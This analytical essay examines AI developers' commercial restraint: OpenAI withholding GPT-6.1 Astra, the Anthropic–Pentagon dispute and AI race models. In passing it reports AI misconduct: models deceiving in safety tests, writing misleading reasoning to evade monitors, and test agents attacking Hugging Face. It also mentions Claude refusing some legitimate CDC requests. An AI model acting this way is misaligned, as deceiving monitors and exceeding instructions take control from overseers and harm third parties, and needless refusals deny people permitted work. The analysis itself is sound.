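OpenAI's Astra announcement distinguishes the danger that malicious people will use the model from the danger that the model will take harmful actions nobody asked for. Withholding a model protects fairly well against the first, provided nobody steals it, but much less against the second, which OpenAI acknowledged also exists during internal development. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running inside an OpenAI test, so a ban on selling them would not have prevented the attack.

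Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra reduced the second danger in one way, because a model on general sale would have worked in a vast number of customers' accounts, and every task is another chance to overstep. But a model in internal use may work on the developer's own research systems, where a mistake or a deception could affect later models.

OpenAI planned to use the same base model for further research, according to Davis (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra After Safety Tests Find Deception*, a short note on the Wall Street Journal's report. A base model is a model before the later training that shapes its behaviour. GPT-6.1's deception may have come from that training, in which case reusing the base is reasonable. Studying the failed model is also the obvious way to learn what went wrong. Since Astra, OpenAI has required models of this class to pass behavioural tests before its staff can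 use them internally. It does not appear to have said whether GPT-6.1 Astra passed.

Internal use also makes withholding a model less costly than withholding other products. Merck earned nothing from Vioxx once it stopped selling the drug, but a developer can use an unsold model to write code and run experiments. It can even gain on rivals, who don't have the model and can't copy it. The developer's net loss is therefore smaller than its lost sales. OpenAI called GPT-6.2 Astra the first model it had released externally to reach the "High" level for helping AI improve itself. The word "externally" suggests that a model with that ability was already in use inside the company, where it would be most useful.

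By November some staff at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that the companies could safely release their newest models at all, Mills (2026) reported for Axios on 24 November in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. The article cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. They said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than anything on sale, and that these were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. One of Anthropic's models had produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproven for more than 150 years. Some of the most advanced models hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the monitors.

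The staff disagreed about what to do. One proposal was to reserve the most advanced models for internal use. The companies could then sell products built with them, in fields such as science and mathematics, but not direct access. Others wanted to stop training new models. Some employees told Mills they feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety.

The sources were anonymous, and worried employees are more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter, so the report can't show how common these views are. Its technical claims are easier to believe because they match what OpenAI had published about Astra. The model had become better at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, and in tests it could sometimes evade the company's monitors.

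An Anthropic spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson said the company's responsibility began in training and that it might slow down or hold back even at a cost. Anthropic had already delayed the first stage of training for one recent model to allow more work on security. OpenAI's spokesperson said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow the pace of releases. Anthropic's answer addresses the danger of unreleased models more directly, because slower releases do little about a model that is dangerous before release.

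If the danger starts in training, pausing training is the closest equivalent to destroying the bottles. OpenAI's two pauses therefore did more about the danger seen at Hugging Face than its decisions about what to sell, although they cost it no immediate revenue. Both pauses were limited. The first stopped certain runs for two weeks and the largest runs for longer. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than eight weeks after the second pause began, so some work on new models must have continued or soon restarted.

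### The four tests

OpenAI had no legal obligation to hold back either model. No regulator had ordered it to delay Astra, and a White House official said the company had informed the administration voluntarily. President Trump opposed slowing down and told reporters in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework required safeguards, but the company could have loosened it, as Anthropic had loosened its own rules in February. The company did face pressure from lawmakers and from its own researchers, some of whom had resigned. The cancellation became public the day before AI executives were due to meet the president, when a cautious announcement was especially useful.

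OpenAI acted early on each model but late on the general problem of agents that exceed their instructions. It held back both models before either had hurt a customer, and it found the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra through its own testing. By then, however, its agents had already attacked one company and misbehaved on government websites. Merck's record with Vioxx was similar.

Both decisions probably cost OpenAI a modest amount for a company of its size, and the cancellation may have saved it money by avoiding another incident. Neither decision lasted long in practice. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* quotes Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, as saying of the delay that keeping humans in charge would take more than "a unilateral temporary pause". The cancellation was in principle permanent, but about a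 month after the planned launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, customers could buy a newer model at a lower price than GPT-6 Astra's.

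## Have AI developers turned away paying customers?

OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra from everyone. A developer can also keep selling a model but refuse a particular customer or use, much as Amazon and Microsoft did with the police in 2020. Google gave up a Pentagon contract in 2018, and Anthropic cut off Chinese-controlled companies in 2025. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the American military use its Claude models for two purposes, and the government responded by trying to cut off much of the company's other business.

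### Google and Project Maven

In 2017 Google began working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to pick out people and vehicles in drone footage. The following spring about 4,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to leave the project, and around a dozen resigned. In June 2018 Google said it would not renew the contract when it ran out in 2019. Days later it published AI principles that included a pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms.

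Google told its staff that the contract was worth $9 million. Emails leaked to The Intercept showed that managers hoped it would eventually bring in $250 million a year, about 0.2% of the 2018 revenue of Google's parent, Alphabet. Google's AI principles may have cost it more revenue than giving up the contract did. In October 2018 it dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud computing deal worth up to $10 billion over ten years, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit those principles. But Google also lacked some of the security certifications it needed, so it might have lost the bid anyway. The Pentagon scrapped the deal in 2021.

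Maven continued without Google, and Palantir, a data analysis company, took over much of the work. Google's pledge lasted six years and eight months, until the company removed the passage on weapons and surveillance in February 2025. Two Google executives wrote at the time that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should help governments support national security. That summer the Pentagon gave Google an AI contract worth up to $200 million.

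The pressure behind the pledge had weakened by then. Google's engineers had forced the company to make the pledge in 2018, but in 2024 Google fired about 50 employees after protests over a contract with the Israeli government. The market for military AI had also grown much larger.

### Chinese-controlled companies

Anthropic barred customers in China, but Chinese groups could still buy Claude through subsidiaries registered elsewhere. In September 2025 it stopped selling to any company more than half owned by firms from China or other countries it does not serve. An executive told the Financial Times that this would cost the "low hundreds of millions of dollars". The following February, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had forgone "several hundred million dollars" in revenue by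 cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

Neither figure came with a time period or an explanation of how it was calculated. Anthropic's revenue run rate was $9 billion at the end of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic nears $20 billion revenue run rate despite Pentagon feud*. If the loss was $300 million a year, it was about 3% of that run rate, a far larger share than any of the technology firms gave up over facial recognition.

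Anthropic gave security reasons for the ban, chiefly that Chinese law can force companies to share data and help the intelligence services. It also said that these companies could use Claude to train competing models. As with Fable 5's filter against distillation, the security and commercial motives are hard to separate. But fear of competition can't be the whole explanation, because the ban also covers Chinese-owned shops and games studios, which don't threaten Anthropic's business. Amodei also used the ban politically, citing it as evidence of the company's loyalty while the Pentagon was threatening to blacklist Anthropic.

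### The two uses Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for military customers was looser than its public one and allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

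That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two.

Amodei argued that today's models are too unreliable to choose and attack targets without a human. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be vital to national defence, and offered to help the Pentagon make them more reliable. On surveillance, he argued that the law had fallen behind the technology. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine those scattered records into a picture of anyone's life.

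Anthropic knew before it refused that the government would retaliate. A senior official had told Axios, as quoted in Scientific American, that the administration would make sure Anthropic would "pay a price". On 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Amodei until 5 pm on the 27th to agree. Otherwise he would designate Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from its systems and that no American company had received before. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, a law for compelling companies to supply the military, to take Claude without the restrictions. Amodei pointed out that Hegseth was threatening to treat Claude both as a danger to national security and as essential to it.

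Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

### What the retaliation could have cost

The Pentagon contract was worth at most $100 million a year, or 0.7% of Anthropic's $14 billion revenue run rate that February. Hegseth's order threatened far more than the loss of that contract because it also applied to other customers' purchases. Taken literally, it covered Amazon, which sells cloud services to the military and supplies much of Anthropic's computing.

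Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, gave the courts sworn estimates of the damage, ranging from hundreds of millions to billions of dollars. If the measures took full effect, Anthropic expected to lose 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and its total 2026 revenue could fall by "multiple billions of dollars". Even a $2 billion loss would be 20 times the most the contract could have brought in that year. Anthropic needed to show that it would suffer serious harm, so Rao's highest figures are best read as estimates for a bad case.

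The formal letter that arrived on 4 March was narrower than Hegseth's post. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, told customers that the letter affected only their use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. More than 100 business customers still contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it, and one partner switched to a rival's model for a non-defence contract with the FDA. Dan Ives, an analyst quoted by Fortune (2026), said companies were putting "pencils down" on Anthropic projects.

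It is unclear how much Anthropic lost. The company says the designation has cost it billions in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The government replied in court that Anthropic's valuation had risen and that its federal contracts were still in place, although the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the Pentagon cancelled its own. Anthropic had about $33 billion in revenue in the first three quarters of 2026. A $2 billion loss would be easy to miss in a company growing that fast, and a shortage of computers would have reduced the loss, as with Mythos.

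### The government's account

Emil Michael, the official who had negotiated with Amodei, wrote a four-page memo to justify the designation. He objected that Anthropic wanted to restrict the military beyond what the law required, and that it had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He also complained that it had conducted the dispute through the press, and that one of its executives had questioned the use of Claude during a military operation. He warned that a hostile supplier could disable or alter the model during a war.

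The complaint about approval is more reasonable than it first sounds. Michael later explained that, at a December meeting, Anthropic had said the military could call to ask for an exception to one of its two limits. An officer with minutes to stop an attack can't wait for a supplier to answer the phone. But Anthropic had offered the exception to loosen its terms. The limits were also only contractual, and Anthropic could not see or block what the military asked Claude.

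In the lawsuit, Anthropic countered the fear of sabotage with evidence that it cannot reach, change or switch off a model once the military has installed it. The government did not rebut this evidence, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands.

A model may also refuse an order because of how its maker trained it. In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of the CDC's requests until Anthropic helped to fix the problem. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argued that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that the military faces too much uncertainty if a vital supplier keeps control over lawful uses. He was writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that backed the government's position. His argument is a good reason for the Pentagon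 to buy from someone else, but it doesn't explain why the Pentagon's contractors should have to stop dealing with Anthropic on unrelated work.

### Two courts, opposite answers

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and challenges to them go to different courts. Anthropic sued in both on 9 March.

| Government action | Court | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order to all federal agencies | District court, San Francisco | Blocked |
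| Hegseth's ban on contractors dealing with Anthropic | District court, San Francisco | Blocked |
| Designation under a defence procurement law | District court, San Francisco | Struck down |
| Designation under a 2018 supply chain law | Appeals court, Washington | Upheld, rehearing requested |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the first three measures on 26 March, less than a month after they began, and ruled against them on 27 August. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, in breach of the First Amendment. One piece of evidence was an email from Michael. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei about a new contract and said, "I think we are very close here." Lin also noted that the government had gone on to discuss using Mythos with a company it called a threat. (In June the same government ordered Anthropic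 to withdraw its newest models.)

The Washington appeals court refused in April to suspend the other designation. At a hearing in May, Judges Katsas and Rao suggested that AI's unpredictability was enough to show a risk, while Judge Henderson accused Hegseth of overreach, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. On 25 September, the court left the designation in place by two votes to one, with Henderson dissenting.

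The judges disagreed over whether a supply-chain risk has to involve bad intentions. The 2018 law covers people who "sabotage" a system or "otherwise manipulate" it to disrupt it or deny its use. Anthropic said Congress had meant spies and saboteurs. The majority took "manipulate" to mean simply to control skilfully, so it judged Anthropic by its actions, whatever the motive. Henderson objected that, on this reading, any contractor willing to enforce limits the Pentagon considers unreasonable becomes a risk. CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in the case, makes a similar complaint in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) and warns that openly agreed licence terms could now get a supplier excluded.

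The two rulings imply very different consequences for the next company that refuses. On Lin's account, the government punished Anthropic for its public criticism, so a developer that refused quietly might have lost only the contract. Under the appeals court's ruling, the refusal itself can justify exclusion. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider on 13 October, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, judged a rehearing likely, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. That is a small number of cases, and it would need to be compared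 with the number in which the court let such rulings stand.

### Who took the work, and who took Anthropic's side

Hegseth had told Amodei that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon on 27 February, within hours of the ban. It accepted use for all lawful purposes, but said the contract ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons where law or policy required human control. OpenAI would run the models on its own cloud systems, with its own safety filters. Amodei called these protections "safety theater" in a memo to staff that later leaked. He apologised for the memo's tone on 5 March.

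The dispute was partly about whether a contract should forbid more than the law does. If a contract requires human control only where Pentagon policy does, the Pentagon can weaken that requirement by changing its policy. Anthropic wanted a limit that would hold even if the policy changed. After heavy criticism, OpenAI announced stronger wording on surveillance that covered personal data bought from commercial sources, the example Amodei had used. If the Pentagon accepted that wording, it gave OpenAI something close to what it had refused Anthropic, which fits Lin's view that the punishment was about more than the contract.

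The public was more sympathetic to Anthropic. Claude topped Apple's US chart of free apps the day after the ban. A million extra subscribers at $20 a month would bring in $240 million a year, more than twice the annual value of the Pentagon contract, but nobody has published how many people subscribed because of the dispute. Anthropic's revenue run rate passed $19 billion in early March, up from about $14 billion a few weeks before. Most of those weeks came before the ban, and The Decoder credits the growth mainly to products such as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

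The dispute probably also improved Anthropic's standing with engineers. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting the company, although their employers stood to gain from its exclusion. Giving in would have hurt that standing, because Anthropic recruits people by promising to take safety seriously. Anthropic told the court that dropping the two limits would "erode the very purpose" for which its founders had set it up.

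### How refusing a use differs from withholding a product

Anthropic never stopped selling Claude, even to the Pentagon. It offered to continue on the terms it had proposed, and after the designation it promised to supply its models at nominal cost until the military had replaced them. Anthropic lost sales by withholding Mythos Preview while the restriction lasted. Refusing the two uses cost it almost nothing until the customer objected, and after that the cost depended on the customer's power.

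A refusal is also harder to enforce than a decision to withhold a model, because Anthropic had no way to check whether the military followed the rules. This may be one reason the Pentagon's demand was hard to explain in practical terms. The restrictions could not have stopped an operation, but ignoring them would have put the Pentagon in breach of contract.

Only one of the two refusals was about a faulty product. Amodei thought Claude might attack the wrong people, which is a safety defect like a treadmill's trapping children. The other refusal, over surveillance, was about civil rights, and that danger grows as the product gets better. Amodei also mentioned a reliability problem, that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended, but fixing it would not have answered his main objection. The surveillance refusal is therefore weaker evidence of how Anthropic would treat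 a model that was dangerous because it malfunctioned.

### The four tests

All three refusals were voluntary. Google's own staff put it under strong pressure to leave Maven, but no law or regulator required it to. The Pentagon refusal was more clearly voluntary than any of the recalls, because the authorities wanted Anthropic to sell and the company risked being blacklisted for refusing. Johnson & Johnson, by contrast, would have risked prosecution if it had left Tylenol on the shelves.

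Google gave up very little. Anthropic's ban on Chinese-controlled companies cost a few per cent of its revenue by its own estimate, though making Claude harder to copy may have offset some of that. The cost of defying the Pentagon is best judged from what Anthropic could have expected on 26 February. If it saw a one in four chance that the government would carry out its threats and the courts would allow them, at a cost of $3 billion, its expected loss was $750 million, plus the contract. Keeping its staff and reputation was also worth a lot, so a company that cared only about money might have refused too, but it would have been taking a serious risk. None of the earlier cases involved a threat as large, explicit and imminent.

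Anthropic's military terms included both limits from the start, before anyone had reported that Claude had been used in either way. Google left Maven before there was public evidence that its software had contributed to a wrongful strike, though the programme was already analysing real footage.

Google's pledge lasted longer than most of the promises about facial recognition, but Google dropped it when military work became more attractive. The ban on Chinese-controlled companies is little more than a year old. Anthropic has kept its two limits through nine months of punishment and lawsuits, but it has always described the one on weapons as temporary. If it lifts that limit, outsiders will have trouble telling whether the models have become reliable enough or the company has lowered its standard.

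## Can an AI developer hold back while its rivals sell?

When Anthropic refused the Pentagon, most of its other customers could keep using its models. But a developer that withholds its best model gives every customer a reason to switch to a rival, and several rivals sell similar models.

Four market conditions made restraint easier in the earlier cases. Johnson & Johnson had 149 other companies to absorb the loss from Tylenol, and it could sell caplets instead of capsules. Sales of facial recognition to police were a tiny share of Amazon's revenue. A company also loses less by stopping if its rivals can't quickly take its customers. DuPont's rivals could do that until governments limited every producer's CFCs.

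### What the developers can afford

Anthropic sells almost nothing but Claude. Its revenue grew twelvefold in 2025 to nearly $4.6 billion (PYMNTS, *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition*, 2026), but its operating loss that year was more than $8 billion (Almazora, *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*, 2026). By the third quarter of 2026, it had an adjusted operating margin of 11% on revenue of $16.8 billion.

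OpenAI also depends mainly on one family of models, but it has published less about its finances. Brookhart, Huang and Patel (2026), in *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B*, put the two companies' combined annual recurring revenue at about $100 billion in July. Anthropic's share was probably between $47 billion (its run rate in May) and $67 billion (four times its third-quarter revenue), which leaves OpenAI with about $33 billion to $53 billion.

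Google's parent, Alphabet, took in more than $400 billion in 2025, mostly from advertising. It could lose as much revenue as OpenAI makes in a year and still be one of the world's richest companies.

Anthropic could afford a short delay too. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that it had more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. Its third-quarter margin implies quarterly costs of about $15 billion. If holding back a model cut revenue by a fifth and costs stayed the same, Anthropic would lose about $1.5 billion a quarter, and its cash would last about 20 years.

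But Anthropic's costs will rise, because it has agreed to buy computing capacity and owes minimum payments even if it leaves that capacity idle. Estimates of the total are $518 billion in Almazora's report, $637 billion in Fried's and about $800 billion in Mowshowitz's. Some of the difference may come from contracts that either side can cancel, such as one with SpaceX worth up to $120.5 billion. If Anthropic had ten years to pay $637 billion, it would owe about $64 billion a year, almost as much as it now takes in. A few weeks' delay would hardly matter on that scale, but a year of selling an outdated model could leave Anthropic unable to pay for capacity it has already ordered.

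AI developers have good substitutes for a model they withhold. Anthropic and OpenAI both had older models to sell while they held back Mythos Preview and Astra, and a developer can also sell the dangerous model with filters, as with Fable 5. But an older model is a good substitute only while rivals have nothing much better, and filters don't help much if the danger is that the model will misbehave on ordinary tasks.

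### How fast customers can leave

Many of Anthropic's customers pay by usage and make no commitment beyond the current year, Fried reports. Its five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, an average of more than $1.6 billion each. Nearly half of its revenue in the first half of the year came through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Those marketplaces also offer other developers' models, so a customer can switch without finding a new supplier.

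When an AI developer holds back a model, its rivals usually fill the gap quickly. In November 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google released new leading models on the 9th, 17th and 18th. A developer that had delayed a release by a month that autumn would have faced at least two newer competing models by the end of the delay. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had warned in June that Anthropic's lead might not last.

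Anthropic's third quarter gives a rough idea of how much revenue a developer loses by falling behind. Mowshowitz thinks the company's models were then less useful in practice than OpenAI's. Revenue still rose by $5.3 billion, but growth slowed sharply, and every ten percentage points of lost growth cost about $1.15 billion that quarter. Customers did not leave in large numbers, perhaps partly because rivals lacked the capacity to serve them, since OpenAI was short of computers too. That protection will weaken as the companies build more data centres.

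On paper, Google is the AI developer best placed to hold back. It invests in Anthropic, rents it computers and takes a fee when customers buy Claude through Google's marketplace, so if Google withheld a Gemini model, some of the lost business would come back to it.

Google's wealth may not be enough, though. Johnson & Johnson's other products did not depend on Tylenol, whereas people who find a better chatbot may stop using Google's search engine, which supports the rest of the company. Google is also investing heavily in AI, and in June it was planning to raise $80 billion to build more capacity, according to Axios. The costliest restraint by AI developers described so far came from Anthropic and OpenAI, which are less able to afford it than Google.

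### A race with two firms

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how far competitors would cut safety if each wanted to finish first. Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute published it as a technical report, and a journal published it as an article in 2016.

In the model, n teams race to build a very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c, between 0 and a maximum μ, and then chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

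A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When μ is small, teams differ little in capability, so cutting corners is a good way to get ahead.

Suppose two firms have e = 1 and μ = 1, and neither knows its own capability or its rival's. If both choose complete safety, each has a 50% chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.5. But a firm that cuts its safety to 0.9 raises its chance of winning to 59.5% and its expected payoff to about 0.54. Its rival has the same incentive, so both keep cutting until they reach a safety level of 0.5. At that point, a further cut to 0.4 would reduce a firm's expected payoff from 0.25 to 0.24. The chance of disaster is then 50%, and each firm's expected payoff is half what it would be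 if both had chosen complete safety.

When nobody knows any team's capability, the safety level at which the cutting stops is

s = μ / (e × n)

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. More teams or more enmity therefore mean less safety. With five firms instead of two, safety in the example falls to 0.2. With two firms and half the enmity, it rises to 1, and the danger disappears.

The surprise is what happens when the firms learn more. This table gives the chance of disaster for μ = 1, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues:

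| Firms | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

A firm that knows it is weak has little hope of winning safely, so it takes more risk. With two firms and an enmity of 1, each sets its safety at half its own capability. The strongest possible firm therefore chooses 0.5, the level both would have chosen if neither had known its own capability, and every weaker firm chooses less.

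When firms have full information about each other, the leader's safety level depends on the size of its lead. Suppose firm A has a capability of 0.8 and firm B has 0.5. If A chose a safety level of 0.5, B could win by cutting its own to just under 0.2. B would accept the nearly 20% chance of success because it gets nothing if A wins. A has to lower its safety level to 0.3, the size of its lead, before B gives up, and the chance of disaster is then 70%. If A's lead were 0.6, it could choose a safety level twice as high.

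AI developers have a fair idea of where their rivals stand, because they publish test results and outsiders rank their systems. The leaders are close together, and in the model a company becomes more reckless as its lead narrows.

The model exaggerates the pressure in one respect, because it has a single finish line and one prize, whereas the company in second place in today's market earns tens of billions of dollars a year, which is like having a low e. It also understates the danger, in that only the winner can cause a disaster in the model. In practice, any developer's agents could do what OpenAI's did to Hugging Face.

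The result about information also covers only what firms know about each other's capability, not what they know about each other's precautions. Two firms that could check each other's safety might agree to keep it high. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can get in the way of such agreements.

### Changing the payoffs

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, accepted that competition could push AI companies to neglect safety. They argued, however, that these companies face a collective action problem, in which everyone would prefer the careful outcome but nobody wants to be careful alone, and that people sometimes solve such problems.

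In a numerical example, two developers each choose to be careful or to rush. If both are careful, they get 6 each, and if both rush, they get 3 each. If only one rushes, it gets 8 and the careful one gets 1. Each developer gets more by rushing, whatever the other does, so both rush.

Now suppose that customers or a regulator punish a developer that rushes alone, so that it gets 5 instead of 8. A developer that is sure its rival will be careful then prefers to be careful too. If it isn't sure, it does better by being careful only when it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. If a careful developer whose rival rushes also gets 2 instead of 1, that threshold falls to one-half.

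Askell and colleagues list five things that help companies cooperate: trust, a large shared gain from cooperating, a small loss for a company that cooperates alone, a small gain for one that cheats, and a large shared loss if everyone cheats. They suggest that companies correct false beliefs about AI development, work together on research problems, open more of their work to oversight, and reward those that meet safety standards.

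They also doubted that being first is always valuable, because a later entrant can copy the leader's research and learn what customers want. Anthropic's experience with the first Claude supports this view. The company held the model back in 2022 and let OpenAI launch ChatGPT first, yet by July 2026 Brookhart and colleagues considered Anthropic the clear winner at making a profit from AI models. But one company's recovery over three years can't show that every delay is harmless, especially now that rivals release models every few weeks.

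Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a single careful company can change its rivals' incentives, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When someone takes a job at Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down about their reason. After a few such messages, he writes, those companies nearly always take more interest in the practice. This is his account of his own strategy, but it is plausible because engineers' opinions also mattered in Google's decision to leave Project Maven.

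Amodei admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that a company trying to stay in the lead speeds up the whole field.

### Promises that depend on rivals

The developers' own safety rules now make some allowance for competition. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework says the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to confirm first that the risks have changed, to announce the adjustment, to check that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Google DeepMind's framework, revised in early 2025, similarly says that the company's adoption of some measures may depend on whether other developers adopt them.

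OpenAI's clause makes some sense for misuse. If criminals can already buy a rival's model that writes cyberattacks, OpenAI protects few people by refusing to sell an equally capable one. The clause makes less sense for models that cause harm by themselves, because each new one adds to the danger. If one developer's model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, a second developer that releases a model with its own 1% chance raises the total risk to nearly 2%.

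The clause also gives the least careful developer some influence over everyone else's standards. Suppose one company releases a model with weak safeguards, a second relaxes its rules but stays a little safer than the first, and a third does the same in response to the second. The second and third could each truthfully say that they were safer than the company they were responding to, even as standards fell across the industry. Armstrong and colleagues describe the same kind of step-by-step decline.

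Anthropic went further in February 2026, when a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the promise to pause unilaterally if a model's abilities outran its safeguards. Since October 2024, the policy had already let Anthropic require weaker safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous level of ability without equivalent protections. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the ability to do useful safety research. It still planned to consider a delay if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

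That condition matches the race model, in which only a firm with a lead can take much care over safety. It also gives Anthropic a lot of discretion, since the company itself would judge both the lead and the risk. When three developers release leading models within ten days, each may think it lacks a large enough lead.

Critics see the change as a broken promise. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works to reduce AI risks, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February change. More than 1,000 people signed within a week. They ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, so they can't all have wanted the same thing from Anthropic.

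Anthropic's share prospectus supports part of the accusation. As Mowshowitz reads it, self-improving AI is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. Anthropic can answer that it wants limits on all developers, and in the race model a firm can sincerely prefer a safe race and still cut corners on safety in an unsafe one. This answers the charge of hypocrisy, but the danger is the same whether a developer races willingly or reluctantly.

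The February change also weakens Anthropic's case that it could be trusted to pause. A promise to pause is most useful when pausing is expensive, and Anthropic withdrew its promise just as its revenue was starting to grow rapidly. In its defence, leaving in place a promise it no longer expected to keep would have misled the public, and it still restricted Mythos Preview two months later, although no rule required it to.

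### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic published the prospectus for its stock market listing on 26 October 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states on the cover that the company is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of the people its conduct affects and with its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Its directors can therefore give up some profit for safety without breaking a duty to shareholders.

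Anthropic's new shareholders will have little power to object. One special share gives the founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a separate trust, whose members have no financial stake, can choose most of the board. Axios suggested that the company's legal status could lead some investors to pay less for its shares. If it did, holding back later would cost the company slightly less, because those investors would already have allowed for some lost profit and would be less surprised by it.

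Anthropic's prospectus discusses danger more openly than such documents usually do. It warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also warns that the Pentagon dispute could lead customers to delay or abandon purchases, whoever wins in court.

The prospectus seems less frank about what Anthropic would give up to reduce the danger. Mowshowitz thinks it plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. The following month, Amodei wrote in an essay that Anthropic had "at many points" given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. This doesn't necessarily contradict the prospectus, because a company may describe past sacrifices proudly in an essay and avoid promising investors new ones. But a prospectus is supposed to warn buyers of anything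 that could reduce their profits. If Anthropic expected to make large sacrifices, it would have had good reason to say so prominently.

According to Fried, between 5% and 7% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers who were breaking its rules. Cutting them off would be a practical test of whether the company can hold back. Some outside experts think much of this revenue came from distillation, so losing these customers would protect Anthropic's business as well as the public. Anthropic may not be able to identify all of them, but enforcing its existing rules would mean giving up far more money than the Pentagon contract was worth.

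### Asking to slow down together

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI research. In September Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had begun to speed up its own development. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable version of the swarm that attacked Hugging Face could take over computers across the internet.

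Amodei proposed three steps. Developers would give outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek a wider agreement that included authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access. It made the limits on progress conditional on cooperation, and Mowshowitz found the same position in the prospectus.

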